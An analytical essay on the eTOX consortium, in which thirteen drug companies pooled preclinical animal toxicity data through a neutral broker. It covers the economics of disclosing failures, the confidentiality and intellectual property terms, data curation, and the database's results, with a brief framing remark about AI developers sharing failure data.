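# How drug companies pool preclinical toxicity data, and what AI developers could take from it

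## Why drug companies keep toxicity data that rivals could use

A preclinical toxicity study tests a compound for harmful effects, mostly in animals, before or alongside the first trials in people. Large drug companies have decades of these studies in their archives, many on compounds that never became drugs, and outsiders have seen very few of the results. In 2010 thirteen companies began to pool part of this material in a European project called eTOX, and other pools followed. A pool here means a body of data, or of models trained on data, that several companies contribute to and draw from. AI developers face a related choice about whether to share what they learn about how their own systems fail, which their competitors could use.

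### What an animal study records

In a repeated-dose study, laboratory staff give animals the compound repeatedly, usually every day, for between a week and many months. Some groups receive a low dose, others a higher one, and a control group none. Most studies use rats, and regulators also expect results from a non-rodent species, often dogs or monkeys. During dosing, the staff record clinical signs, which are changes they can observe from outside, such as hair loss or skin lesions. They also measure blood chemistry, because certain enzymes rise when the liver is injured. When the study ends, they kill the animals, weigh the organs and look for visible damage. A pathologist then examines slices of tissue under a microscope for signs of harm such as dead cells and inflammation.

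Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014), in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies*, describe what they could extract from such reports for the eTOX database. For findings that a person judges by eye, they recorded how many animals in each dose group were examined, how many were affected and how severely. For measured quantities, they recorded each group's average and spread. Some reports also include the study scientists' judgement of whether the compound caused the finding, which is useful because untreated animals have abnormalities too.

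A company runs several of these studies on a compound that stays in development. Short studies come first, to find a workable range of doses. The pivotal study, which usually lasts 28 days, supports the first trial in people, and longer "chronic" studies support later trials. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases and colleagues, 2012) cites a figure of about 35% for the share of drug development projects that fail on toxicity at the preclinical stage. It also reports that most companies had added an early "minitox" test, in which animals were dosed for one or two weeks, purely to predict the result of the larger, more expensive study. Companies used animals for this because the computer models and cell tests of the time predicted those results poorly.

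Toxicologists can also make that forecast by read-across, which means estimating the toxicity of an untested compound from old results on similar ones. If three compounds similar to a new candidate all damaged rat livers at modest doses, the candidate's developers have reason to check the liver early, or to change the molecule before testing it in animals. Read-across works only if they know the chemical structures of the compounds in the old studies. Those structures are usually the part of the record that the owner least wants to share.

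### Why the results stay in the archive

Some of the reasons are mundane. Journals have little interest in routine toxicology reports, as Briggs and colleagues point out, and the public has little interest in compounds that failed. Much of what looks like secrecy was neglect. The reports mostly sat in archives as paper or scanned pages, which companies could not search and so could not share. In 2012, none of the thirteen eTOX companies could tell from its own records which kind of liver damage its compounds most often caused in rats.

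The commercial reasons are harder to overcome. A company that abandons one compound often keeps working on related ones, so publishing the failed compound's structure would show competitors what it is pursuing. Briggs and colleagues note in the 2012 paper that a company may also "re-discover" a structure from a terminated project for a different disease, and they describe knowledge of structures and their pharmacology as a drug company's main asset. The companies disagreed about which data were most sensitive, with some worrying most about drugs already on the market and others about projects still in development.

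A rival could use the same record as a warning. In *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, Akcigit and Liu (2013) model two firms to show why the one with the warning would keep it secret. Both firms start on a risky line of research that might yield a large prize or might be a dead end. A second line offers a smaller but certain prize. Each firm can see the other's successes, because successes lead to patents, but it cannot see the other's failures or which line the other is working on. A firm that discovers the dead end moves to the second line without telling its rival, and faces no competition there while the rival stays on the first.

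Akcigit and Liu find that firms strictly prefer to hide a failure if that second line of research has any value at all. If it has none, hiding brings no advantage. The rival then wastes effort on a line that has already failed. Secrecy can also lead firms to drop good lines of research, because a firm that has heard nothing for a long time may suspect that its competitor has already found a dead end and moved on.

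Real drug companies are rarely in a winner-takes-all race as pure as this stylised one, but it still complicates the common use of *precompetitive* for work that rivals do together because they do not expect to compete on it. On Akcigit and Liu's account, a failure keeps its competitive value for as long as the two firms are still racing somewhere else, so a failed compound is not precompetitive just because nobody is going to sell it. They propose that a third party collect payments from both firms in advance and pay whichever one promptly reports a dead end.

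### How firms react to a rival's failure

Economists cannot observe how firms react to animal data that stay private, so the evidence on how much the warning is worth in practice comes from human trials, whose failures companies usually announce. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects, each one drug for one disease, that were in phase II between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. He sorted rivals' failures by whether the failed drug was for the same disease and whether it acted on the same biological target in the same way, which he treats as sharing a technology. He then compared how often firms dropped their own projects in the two quarters after news of a rival's failure with how often they dropped projects of the same age and disease area when there was no such news.

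The rate at which firms quit projects rose by 109% when the failed drug shared both the disease and the technology, and by 17% when it shared only the technology. When it shared only the disease, the rate did not change on average, although firms facing few competitors became more likely to carry on. Firms abandoned an average project at a rate of 1.2% a quarter, so most projects would continue even if that rate doubled. But the pattern is clear enough that news that an approach does not work affects firms' decisions more than the benefit of having one fewer competitor.

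Krieger found no rise in exits in the three quarters before news of a competitor's failure, and the pattern held among projects too young to have finished their own trials. This makes it unlikely that similar drugs were just failing at about the same time, without companies learning from each other. Some companies have also explained their decisions publicly. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug with the same mechanism and cited that failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own version, which it had bought in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

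Krieger roughly estimates that without this kind of learning, firms would have ended 129 fewer projects (about 5%) and run 1,683 more project-quarters of phase II trials. He estimates that the learning led firms to redirect over $2 billion, but warns that the calculation ignores how companies would change their behaviour if rivals disclosed nothing.

These numbers may not apply directly to animal data, because Krieger left out preclinical failures, reasoning that they matter little to a project already in phase II. He also found that phase III projects did not respond to phase II failures. Firms seem to learn from rivals at the same stage or a later one. If so, animal results should be most useful to a company whose own compound is still at the animal stage or earlier. This is plausible, but his study did not test it.

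He also cites a review of 142 AstraZeneca projects by Cook and colleagues, who traced about half of the safety failures in clinical trials to the drug's intended target and the other half to unintended effects elsewhere in the body. A failure caused by the target is a warning to everyone working on that target, whatever the structure of their molecule. To learn from an off-target failure, a rival would mostly need to know the drug's structure. A company that wants to keep rivals from learning from either kind of failure therefore has to withhold both the target and the structure.

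How much detail companies disclose also affects what their rivals do. The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required companies to publish the designs and results of clinical trials, including failed ones. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, found that companies then became about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones. The effect was stronger for diseases where industry ran most of the trials. That fits the idea that companies were learning from each other's disclosures, because academics had already been publishing theirs under a rule that medical journals announced in 2004.

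Before the law, a suspension by one company made others working on the same disease *less* likely to suspend. This need not contradict Krieger, because Hsu and colleagues count every company working on the disease as a peer, whatever its technology, and that is mostly the group in which Krieger found no average response. The difference after 2007 was that companies could read how and why a trial had failed. I think one fairly direct implication for toxicity data is that knowing only that a compound was dropped is worth much less to a rival than having the study report.

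Compulsory disclosure has a drawback, which is that firms may delay their own trials to wait for rivals' results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tightened its reporting rules in 2017. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, found that companies then reported 75% of unsuccessful phase II trials, up from 60%. (Reporting of successful trials rose less, from 85% to 92%, so companies had been holding back their failures in particular.) But the median phase II trial also grew longer, from roughly 700 days to about 900. The paper acknowledges that rising costs or new trial methods could explain this change. It has better evidence that firms became less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported, a pattern that appeared only after 2017. The paper calls this informational free-riding, because a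 firm waits to learn from experiments its rivals have paid for. Animal studies probably leave less room for it, since each company still has to test its own compound.

Competition also discourages disclosure when companies have some choice. Kao (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics*, found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13% less likely to report its own trial results. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, one reason is the fear that posted findings could reveal side effects and so save a rival time and money.

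### The contributor's dilemma

An example with invented numbers shows why a voluntary pool can stay empty. Thirteen firms each hold one toxicity study. Each study is worth 1 unit to each of the other twelve firms, and a firm that contributes its study loses 4 units, counting both the work of extracting the data and the commercial risk. If all thirteen contribute, each gains 12 and loses 4, for a net gain of 8. A firm that alone withholds its study still gains 12 from the others and loses nothing. Withholding leaves a firm 4 units better off whatever the others do, and if every firm reasons this way, none contributes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison that eTRANSAFE, the European successor to eTOX, also made.

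The simplest repair is to give access only to contributors.

| If the other twelve contribute | Pool open to everyone | Pool open to contributors only |
|---|---|---|
| The firm contributes | 8 | 8 |
| The firm withholds | 12 | 0 |

Under this rule, contributing is the better choice only if the pool has at least six members. A firm that joins four others receives 4 and loses 4, so it gains nothing. Somebody therefore has to get the first six firms to join at the same time. Firms can also still free-ride, which means drawing on the pool while contributing little or nothing of value. A firm could share a study that nobody wants, lose nothing by doing so, and still receive the full 12. An access rule therefore needs a test of what counts as a contribution.

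Some studies should not be shared in full. Suppose a study concerns a compound whose relatives are still in development, and its owner would lose 20 by disclosing it. The other twelve firms would gain 12 between them, so sharing the full study would leave the group 8 worse off. Now suppose the owner shares the study but withholds the compound's structure. The recipients can't use it for read-across, but the animal results can still help answer other questions, such as how often a rise in a liver enzyme accompanies damage visible under a microscope. If the study is now worth 0.4 to each recipient and the owner loses 0.5 by sharing it, the recipients gain 4.8 between them and the group gains 4.3 overall.

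The owner, though, still loses 0.5. It will share only if something else makes up the loss, such as access to the other firms' studies or a payment of the kind Akcigit and Liu propose. It also has to trust that the structure will stay hidden, which is hard if a competitor runs the database. Drug companies have often used an honest broker, a neutral organisation that holds the members' data and gives access only on the terms each owner has agreed to.

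## eTOX: the terms on which thirteen companies opened their archives

A public funding programme brought the thirteen eTOX firms together, and Lhasa Limited, a charity in Leeds, England, acted as a neutral intermediary.

According to a 2012 paper by Briggs and colleagues, the idea for eTOX came from a group of preclinical safety specialists in the industry who realised in 2008 that their companies together held the world's largest collection of unpublished, high-quality animal toxicity data. The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), a partnership between the European Union and the European drug industry's trade association, then invited bids for a project to share these data and build prediction software from them.

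IMI signed up the companies before the universities and small firms. When it published its first call for projects in spring 2008, ten companies had already signed up for the toxicity topic, as Ward reported in *Follow-up* (2008). Universities and small firms then had from 1 June to 15 July to form consortia and apply to do the publicly funded part of the work. Eleven consortia applied, and independent experts picked one, which joined the companies to prepare the project. This order meant that no company had to commit first and hope that others would follow.

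The companies were risking little money at this stage. Ward lists their planned contribution as €5 million and IMI's as about €4 million, which made this the smallest of the call's thirteen research topics. IMI expected to award its first grants at the start of 2009, but eTOX did not officially begin until 1 January 2010. According to Briggs and colleagues, the partners first had to find a way to protect the companies' secrets.

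IMIM (2010), the Barcelona research institute that led the academic side, announced a budget of €13 million over five years. Top-up funding later extended the project to December 2016 and, according to Briggs and colleagues (2014), brought the total to €18.7 million. Janssen, Sanofi and Servier joined, raising the number of companies from ten to thirteen, and by the end eleven academic institutions and six small firms were working with them.

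### What a company gave and what it kept

Under IMI's terms, drug companies contribute in kind, with staff time, data or services instead of cash, and public money pays the universities and small firms. Across the first call, the EU offered up to €122.7 million and the companies an estimated €172.5 million in kind. Each company in eTOX mainly gave old reports and the time of the staff who found, cleared and checked them. In return, it got the data the other twelve were willing to share, and a database and prediction models that outside specialists built with public money.

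Each company also kept ownership of the data it brought. Under the intellectual property policy that IMI (2007) wrote for its projects, each participant remains the exclusive owner of its "background", which it already has when it joins. "Foreground", which participants produce during the project, belongs to whoever generates it. The eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017) follows the same division, listing Lhasa as the owner of the finished database and noting that the data inside still belong to the companies.

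A company that owned data did not fully control who used them. During an IMI project, participants may use each other's background free of charge as far as the project requires. Afterwards they may keep using it as far as they need it to apply the project's results in research, either free or on "fair and reasonable terms". IMI's example of such research is a for-profit company using the results as a tool to develop its medicines. Outsiders can also demand a licence on fair and reasonable terms after the project ends. A company that leaves the project early must still give the other participants access, and one that sells its data must pass the obligation on to the buyer.

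Before signing, a company could ask IMI to exempt particular data from the outsiders' rights, but IMI was to agree only in exceptional circumstances. If these had been the only terms, a company with a sensitive chemical structure in its archive would have had good reason to stay out.

Each company was protected by its control over which data became background. Data held before the project count as background only if the participants identify them in their project agreement. IMI's legal manager, Magali Poinot, explained in a presentation that the partners must conclude this contract before IMI's grant agreement and adapt it to their project's needs. The owner can also attach confidentiality conditions to any access it grants. Participants may add data that they generate later, but do not have to. This mattered for eTOX because the thirteen companies together ran about 925 new repeat-dose studies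 a year, and in 2012 Briggs and colleagues could only hope that most of these would reach the project.

In a later note, IMI (2010) tied its separate rules to the precompetitive nature of the work. In practice, under the 2007 policy, this means that a project's objectives may not include developing or selling a marketable drug or diagnostic. The test depends on what the partners do together, not on what their data would be worth to a rival. eTOX was clearly precompetitive by that test, but if Akcigit and Liu are right about the value of a hidden failure, some of the data that went into it had competitive value.

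Universities and research institutes thought the policy was too generous to the drug companies. EARTO, an association of European research and technology organisations, objected in its *Statement Concerning the Intellectual Property Policy* (2008) that access rights could extend beyond a participant's own subsidiaries. IMI's definition of an affiliate does include parent and sister companies as well. LERU, the League of European Research Universities, complained that "research use" was so vague that it covered indirect commercial exploitation, and that nobody would monitor when a company went beyond research use. It also thought the negotiations had been unequal enough to deter academics from taking part.

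IMI was reviewing the policy by July 2010. That month, BIO Deutschland's *Joint Statement on the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI)* (2010) repeated concerns that critics had raised since the programme's launch. These complaints are some evidence that IMI had set terms that favoured the companies, which held the data eTOX needed.

### Who could see what

IMI's rules determined who owned the data, but not which parts of a record a competitor would see. To decide that, the eTOX partners sorted their data into four classes. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* (Cases, Briggs and colleagues, 2014) describes them as follows.

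| Class | What the other members saw | Who else had access |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Structure and all available data | Anyone who asked |
| Non-confidential | Structure and toxicity data | Nobody outside the project |
| Confidential | Toxicity data, without the structure or pharmacology | Lhasa held the hidden part; model builders could use it under a secrecy agreement with the owner |
| Private | Nothing | Nobody except the owner |

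Very little of the data was public. To help sell the system after the grant ended, the consortium planned to release a sample of 96 studies on 58 compounds, donated by eight of the companies. It anonymised even this sample and left out the clinical signs. Michel Goldman, who ran IMI at the time, defended this caution in an NC3Rs interview, *The eTOX consortium and the 3Rs*. He said that some people outside industry wanted data released for political reasons, which was not in the public interest, and that those who pool and analyse the data should do it responsibly. His reasons support handling the data carefully, but they do not show that publishing more would have done harm.

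The confidential class allowed the partial sharing in the earlier example, because a company could classify a compound separately from its study. Companies used this option often. In the April 2014 release, 477 of the 1,214 compounds (39%) came without a structure. That share had fallen to a quarter by the end of the project, according to *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment* by Sanz, Pognan and colleagues.

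A company could still use its records in the class of unshared data to test the project's models. Because the compounds in those records had played no part in building the models, the company would learn how far to trust the predictions for its own chemistry, without showing anyone the records.

The people building those models also needed the hidden structures to relate toxic effects to chemistry. One solution was for the model builder to sign a secrecy agreement with the company that owned the data. This let a university group work with structures that the other drug companies could not see.

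Another was masking, which the project's official objective mentions in CORDIS, the EU's research database. The plan in 2012 was to consider replacing sensitive structures with molecular descriptors, which are numbers calculated from a structure, such as its weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. A model can learn from these numbers which kinds of molecule tend to damage the liver. The partners wanted a conversion that nobody could easily reverse to recover the structure.

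A chemist who suspected which molecules a competitor was working on could try to undo this kind of masking by calculating the same numbers for each one and looking for a match. Because the mathematics alone was not enough protection, all the partners signed an agreement not to try to reverse-engineer masked structures.

These measures protect companies that contribute records, but companies searching the database also have confidential information to protect, because their scientists have to enter a new drug candidate's structure to find similar compounds. The consortium therefore designed its search and prediction software, eTOXsys, so that each company could install it behind its own firewall and run searches without sending structures outside the company. The companies received the final in-house version in January 2017, the month after the grant ended.

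Local installation carries a risk for contributors. Once a copy of the shared database is on a competitor's servers, the owner of a record cannot see who reads it and would find it hard to take back. Contributors of non-confidential data therefore depend mostly on the contract for protection. Confidential structures are safer because Lhasa releases them only to model builders whom the owner has approved.

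### Why the companies trusted Lhasa

Lhasa Limited is a not-for-profit organisation that promotes the sharing of data and knowledge in chemistry and the life sciences. Briggs and colleagues give two reasons for choosing it. It had already handled exchanges of confidential data between drug companies, including test results on manufacturing impurities, and it had a toxicity database, Vitic Nexus, that the partners could adapt instead of starting from nothing. Users could search Vitic Nexus by chemical structure and type of finding at the same time.

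Each of the thirteen companies signed a bilateral non-disclosure agreement with Lhasa. Separate agreements between every pair of companies would have meant negotiating 78 instead of thirteen. A company also did not have to judge how well its competitors would guard a secret structure, because none of them would hold it.

Lhasa kept the confidential files in a separate database from the one that members could search. It also administered the secrecy agreements between data owners and model builders, and controlled access to the data once they had signed. Each owner, not Lhasa, decided who could see its confidential structures, so a model builder who wanted confidential data from five companies needed agreements with all five.

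Lhasa had a financial interest in the project, since it owned the finished database and the partners planned to license the non-confidential part to paying customers. That interest gave it a reason to attract more data and keep contributors happy, and it was not competing with any of them to develop a drug. An honest broker here has to be neutral between the contributors, but it can still gain from the project.

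According to the eTOX Consortium, later projects also used an honest broker. In a draft funding topic from April 2026, IMI's successor, the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI, 2026), said that new work on preclinical safety should build on the data-sharing structures of earlier projects, including eTOX.

### From the archive to the database

Suppose a company wants to contribute a 28-day rat study that it has as a scanned document. In the first step, clearance, its lawyers and research managers decide whether the report can be shared outside the company, and in which class.

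Companies had found that extracting data from their reports by hand in-house was slow and expensive, so the partners tested several contractors on a small, varied set of reports. They shortlisted three based on quality, confidentiality, capacity and price. Each company could send its reports to one of the three or extract the data itself.

The contractor enters measurements that did not change as well as those that did, since a model needs negative results too. It copies the wording of each finding exactly. Most of the companies had no list of the terms their pathologists used until somebody compiled one from the reports.

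The company checks the contractor's work and sends it to Lhasa over a secure connection, with confidential and non-confidential information in separate files. Lhasa then checks it against common rules for entering data and drawing structures. Without these rules, two companies could draw the same compound differently and the database would treat it as two compounds.

Finally, curators match each copied term to a standard one, so that a search for a finding also picks up reports that describe it in other words. A second scientist has to approve every match. Users see the original and standard terms side by side when the record appears in the next release. Every month, each company also had to fill in a tracking sheet showing when it had cleared each report, when the report went to the contractor and to Lhasa, and which release included it.

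### Where the reports got stuck

At the start of the project, the companies estimated that they held roughly 10,700 eligible reports on studies lasting one to four weeks, covering about 1,900 compounds. By the time of the 2012 paper, about two years in, they had identified 2,091 reports to share and sent 1,648 to contractors. The contractors had finished 106, and 15 were in the database.

At that point, more reports were waiting for extraction than for legal clearance, because the companies had already sent off nearly four-fifths of the reports they had identified. The contractors then caught up quickly. Cases and colleagues report that by the end of 2012 the contractors had extracted 2,087 of the 2,904 reports the companies had cleared. But only half the companies had contributed anything to the database, and its latest release covered just 160 compounds. The companies or Lhasa were presumably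 still checking much of the extracted material.

Clearance limited how much data could enter the process. Three years into a planned five-year project, the companies had cleared 2,904 reports, little more than a quarter of their original estimate. Each company classified its data by its own procedure, and most needed separate permission for each structure or report. They had to go repeatedly to the heads of research and to the patent and licensing departments about compounds that many of the people involved had probably never worked on.

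In some companies, staff had to get approval for every report even when the compound's structure was already in the shared database. Bayer instead worked out a procedure to get general permission for either full or restricted sharing.

The delay affected the model builders most. Universities had public money to build prediction models but, for much of the first three years, very little company data to build them from. Confidential data took even longer to arrive because of the separate secrecy agreements. The consortium later wrote a standard procedure for handling outsiders' data requests, and concluded that it should have had one for its own model builders from the beginning.

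Any member could read the non-confidential data, regardless of how much it had contributed, so at the end of 2012 the companies that had given nothing could read what the rest had released. In the example of the contributor's dilemma, a rule like this rewards a firm for holding back. There is little sign that companies exploited it, and with 160 compounds in the database they had little to gain by doing so. By April 2014 all thirteen had contributed, and the database ended with more than 8,000 studies.

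Sanz and colleagues, who include the project's coordinators, credit the contracts and technical safeguards with helping to overcome the companies' reluctance, along with trust built up by working together, outside pressure to share data, and a snowball effect as more companies joined in. The jump from half the companies to all of them in under a year and a half fits a snowball effect. But it also fits thirteen legal departments starting at about the same time and some taking much longer than others, so we can't tell from the timing how much trust or other companies' example contributed.

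### What the consortium would have done differently

In its final report, the eTOX Consortium blames part of the delay on letting each company decide how to classify its data. It recommends that future projects set a reasonable target at the start for the share of data that companies will make non-confidential. Scientists who want to share data could then show the target to their legal department, and partners would notice early when a company is falling behind. The consortium acknowledges that some companies' contributions fell short.

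If a target for the share of non-confidential data counted only what a company puts into the pool, the company could meet it by keeping its sensitive studies private instead of entering them as confidential. The pool would then lose animal results that the company could have shared without the chemical structures. To avoid this, the partners could measure the target against all the eligible data in a company's archive, but they would have to rely on the company for an honest count of what the archive contains.

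The consortium also recommends starting work under confidentiality agreements while legal clearance is pending. The eTOX partners had signed such agreements but still waited for clearance before using much of the data. A confidentiality agreement is partly meant to make it safe to share a document before deciding what to publish, so the companies were often applying two protections where one might have been enough for early modelling work.

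The consortium's broadest recommendation is good legal coordination in every phase of any project that reuses archived data. The consortium does not spell out what this would involve, but a legal coordinator could, for example, have turned Bayer's general permission into a template and taken it to the other twelve companies in the first year, before their staff began asking for approval one compound at a time.

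## eTOX: what the shared database held and how it was used

When the grant ended in December 2016, the eTOX database held 8,196 studies on 1,947 compounds, with nearly nine million observations and measurements. Sanz and colleagues break the studies down as follows.

| Species | Length of dosing | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Rat 58% | Up to 28 days 74% | By mouth 77% |
| Dog 28% | 29 to 91 days 17% | Into a vein 14% |
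| Monkey 7% | Longer, up to two years 9% | Other 9% |
| Mouse 5% | | |

The pool had the most data on harm that appears in rats within a month, and much less on damage that develops slowly. The eTOX Consortium's final report gives a slightly lower total of 8,047 studies. It also lists 68 cancer studies, 43 studies of effects on vital functions such as heart rhythm, and 38 skin-allergy tests. Those add up to 149, exactly the difference between the two totals, so probably only the higher total includes them.

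Users could see the chemical structure of 75% of the compounds. The records named the biological target for 44% and the intended disease for 16%. Nearly 20% of the compounds were FDA-approved drugs. The rest had not necessarily failed for safety reasons, because some were presumably still in development or sold only outside the United States, and companies also drop compounds for other reasons.

### How much of the archives this was

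The figure of 8,196 isn't directly comparable with the 10,736 eligible reports that the companies estimated at the start, so the ratio of about three-quarters doesn't reliably show how much of their data they shared. The estimate covered only studies lasting one to four weeks, but a quarter of the studies in the final database lasted longer. A report can also describe more than one study, and the 8,047 studies came from a little over 7,000 reports.

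About 6,100 of the studies lasted 28 days or less, and these would have come from roughly 5,300 reports. By that count, the companies shared about half of the original estimate. This is still rough, because the estimate came from a survey and the companies kept running new studies throughout the project.

The published percentages are just as easy to misread, because they appear to measure different things. In their 2012 paper, Briggs and colleagues expected that the companies could fully share about 20% of their data, while users could eventually see the structures of 75% of the compounds. The 20% appears to refer to the reports in the companies' archives, since the 2,091 reports they had picked out for sharing by then are about a fifth of the 10,736. The 75% refers to compounds already in the database, so keeping a compound entirely private reduced the share of its archive that a company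 disclosed but did not affect the 75%.

The database had 477 compounds without a structure in April 2014 and about 490 at the end, while the total grew by more than 700. The share of compounds without a structure therefore fell, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the companies became more open. They could have disclosed some old structures while adding new hidden ones, or they could have turned to less sensitive compounds, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

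### Making the records comparable

The reports contained 105,000 different terms for findings, which the curators reduced to 7,300 standard ones. They separated the finding from the organ, so that "liver necrosis" became "liver" and "necrosis" (dead tissue) and a user could search for necrosis anywhere in the body. They also arranged the terms in a tree, so that a search for "inflammation" finds reports of chronic inflammation as well as reports that used only the broader word.

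The terms pathologists use for what they see under the microscope were the hardest to standardise. A core team from four companies met every two weeks to work on them, and by April 2014 the project had matched 67% of these terms, compared with 98% of organ names.

Two results described in the same terms may still not be comparable. Toxicologists choose doses separately for each compound, partly to provoke visible harm, so liver damage at a very high dose in a dying animal means something different from the same damage at a modest dose. Cases and colleagues also note that one visible condition can have several causes, which would be hard to cover with a single model. The project's modellers therefore had to select studies with similar species, routes and lengths of dosing, and then decide which findings to group together as liver toxicity, for example. They worked out some of these rules with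 toxicologists and pathologists at two four-day "hackathons".

The project could then identify the most common kind of liver toxicity, which no member had been able to do in 2012. Briggs and colleagues reported that it was hepatocyte hypertrophy, an enlargement of the liver's main cells, although a third of the microscope terms were still unmatched at the time.

### What the pooled studies showed

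In the largest published analysis, Briggs and colleagues (2014) tested how well blood measurements reveal changes in the liver. The usual warning sign is a rise in alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that injured liver cells leak. Of the 1,214 compounds in the April 2014 release, they found 797 with both ALT results and microscope findings for the liver. They used the original study scientists' judgement of whether the compound had caused each change.

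| | Compound changed ALT | Compound did not change ALT |
|---|---|---|
| Compound changed the liver | 135 | 206 |
| Compound did not change the liver | 64 | 392 |

ALT therefore flagged only 40% of the compounds that changed the liver (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 86% of those that did not (its specificity). It was still the best single marker tested. Enlarged cells do not necessarily leak enzymes, so some of the changes it missed may have been harmless.

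Briggs and colleagues then counted a compound as positive if either ALT or a second marker had changed. With alkaline phosphatase, another enzyme, as the second marker, sensitivity rose to 48% and specificity to 88%. False positives fell from 64 to 53, but adding a second marker in this way can't reduce false positives on the same set of compounds. The combined test covered 780 compounds instead of 797, with a different split between those with and without liver changes, so at least part of the rise in specificity must come from the change of sample.

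Counting by compound has another weakness. A compound that raised ALT in dogs and altered the liver in rats could count as a successful warning even though no single study showed both. The study scientists could presumably also see the blood results when they judged the liver, which would make the blood and liver findings agree more often.

Even so, this result would have been hard to get from one company's archive. It did not require chemical structures, so studies in which the owner had hidden the compound were as useful for it as any others.

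The same paper describes a case where structures did matter. A drug project had two candidates for a target related to the prostaglandin E receptor. In a short rat study, both reduced the animals' red blood cells and raised their platelets, white cells and immature red cells. Both molecules contained a benzoic acid group, and the chemists wanted to know whether removing it would prevent these changes.

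They searched the database for other compounds with that group. Of these, 18% had caused changes in the blood, compared with 26% of all compounds, so there was no sign that the group was the cause. This evidence was thin, because only 1.1% of the compounds contained the group, which is about 13 at most, and 18% of 13 is two or three.

A search for the pattern of blood changes was more informative. It found 20 compounds, two of which resembled the candidates and blocked a related receptor, EP1. Both rats and dogs given these compounds had shown the changes. The effect therefore probably came from what the drugs were designed to do, in which case changing their structure would not have helped. The chemists could reach this conclusion only because the owner of those two compounds had disclosed their structures and target.

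Briggs and colleagues write that the database helped "without any additional animal experiments", but they do not say what the project team did next or whether anyone cancelled a planned experiment.

### Safe limits for impurities

Another analysis could affect companies outside the project. Drugs contain traces of manufacturing by-products, and an international guideline, ICH Q3A, sets a level above which a company must justify an impurity's safety, sometimes with an animal study. According to Scientific Update, which runs courses for industrial chemists, the limit is 1 mg or 0.15% of the drug, whichever is lower, for doses under 2 grams. That limit assumes lifetime exposure, but patients in an early trial may take the drug for only a few weeks.

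In 2017, Harvey, Teasdale and colleagues used eTOX data to study what the limit on drug impurities should be for shorter exposures. The data were the highest dose in each study at which the animals showed no harm. Sanz and colleagues report that the results supported 1 mg a day as a safe lifetime dose for impurities that do not damage DNA, and higher limits for short periods. A trade e-book, *Analytical Method and QC Testing Strategies for Biologics Production*, gives the proposed limit for exposures under six months as 5 mg a day or 0.7%, whichever is lower. If regulators accepted that limit, companies would have to test fewer impurities in animals during early trials.

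Cases and colleagues had earlier done a smaller calculation of the same kind, comparing harmless doses in two-week and four-week studies. The harmless dose over four weeks was typically about half the harmless dose over two weeks. But all 28 studies came from one company, which could have made the comparison alone once its own reports were searchable. Some of what eTOX achieved came from digitising old reports and did not require rivals to share data.

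### The prediction models

By the end, the partners had built nearly 200 models, but few addressed the problem IMI had set up the project to solve. Only 12 predicted organ damage in living animals. Another 97 predicted effects on vital functions, and 30 predicted the results of cell tests for organ toxicity. Most of the rest dealt with how the body absorbs, transports and breaks down a drug.

The number of models is also a poor measure of what the pooled reports contributed. In late 2014, almost five years into the project, none of the 74 models online used the companies' reports. The modellers had trained them on public data, partly because the animal results were hard to compare. Sanz and colleagues write that the partners later used the eTOX database along with public sources, but they do not say how many of the final models depended on it.

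They also don't show how often the models were right. The consortium had a procedure for verifying each model, which checked the quality of the training data, the consistency of the predictions and the completeness of the documentation. Some models also came with an estimate of how reliable each prediction was, based partly on how closely the molecule resembled those in the training data. These precautions are sensible, but a model can pass all the checks and still predict badly for a new compound.

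The companies were well placed to test the 12 organ-toxicity models independently on the studies they had kept private. Neither Sanz and colleagues nor the consortium's final report gives results from such a test, so the two main accounts of the finished project do not show how much the models improved on what toxicologists could already do.

### What the project claimed for itself

Sanz and colleagues write that the eTOX software had entered the daily practice of early safety assessment. Its main use was read-across. One company found that, for more than 15% of the compounds in the database, another company had worked on the same target. This overlap could help it judge whether an early toxic effect came from the target or from the particular molecule. Sanz and colleagues also suggest that a company could sometimes compare its compound with a competitor's without running a new animal study.

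All this is plausible, but it comes from people who built the system or worked for companies that used it. Neither their paper nor the final report names a drug candidate that a company dropped or redesigned because of eTOX, or gives a number for animals saved. *Unlocking the potential of in silico chemical safety assessment*, a symposium report, credits eTOX with "demonstrable success", but in a discussion of whether companies can be persuaded to share sensitive data.

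The missing numbers are only weak evidence that nothing changed. A toxicologist who finds a worrying precedent may advise a chemist to try another molecule, and no one would publish that or know what would have happened otherwise. But the companies could have recorded how often a search led them to change or cancel a planned study, and they had a reason to, because the project had an animal-welfare goal from the start.

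### Who could use it after 2016

The original proposal had no plan for keeping the database going after the grant ended. The partners wrote one only when they received the extra funding. They decided to sell access, starting in early 2017, and small firms from the consortium took charge of sales under a User Board of partner representatives.

The board was to set "fair and reasonable" fees based on the number of users, whether the customer was a business rather than a university or regulator, and, for a business, its size. Fees would also reflect any new data the customer contributed. During the project, members could read the shared data regardless of what they had contributed, so this was the first time that contributing affected the terms of access. Such a discount weakens the incentive to free-ride if it is large enough to cover the cost and risk of releasing a study. The final report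 gives no prices, so we can't tell whether the discount was large enough.

Outsiders who did not want to pay could use the public sample of 58 substances, about 3% of the compounds. Researchers could also request specific data, and several had done so by 2014. Under the project's procedure, an access officer checked whether the data were confidential and a scientific panel made a recommendation, but the company that owned the data made the final decision. The company could also run the search itself and share only the answer.

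### Public money and private data

One could object that, under these terms, taxpayers helped pay for a resource they could barely access, which is close to LERU's early complaint about commercial exploitation.

The project's defenders can reply that the companies, rather than the public, had already paid for the animal studies, and that without guarantees of confidentiality they would probably have left the reports in their archives. The public also got some software free, since Novartis released the term-matching software as open source and the project published several of its modelling and text-mining tools.

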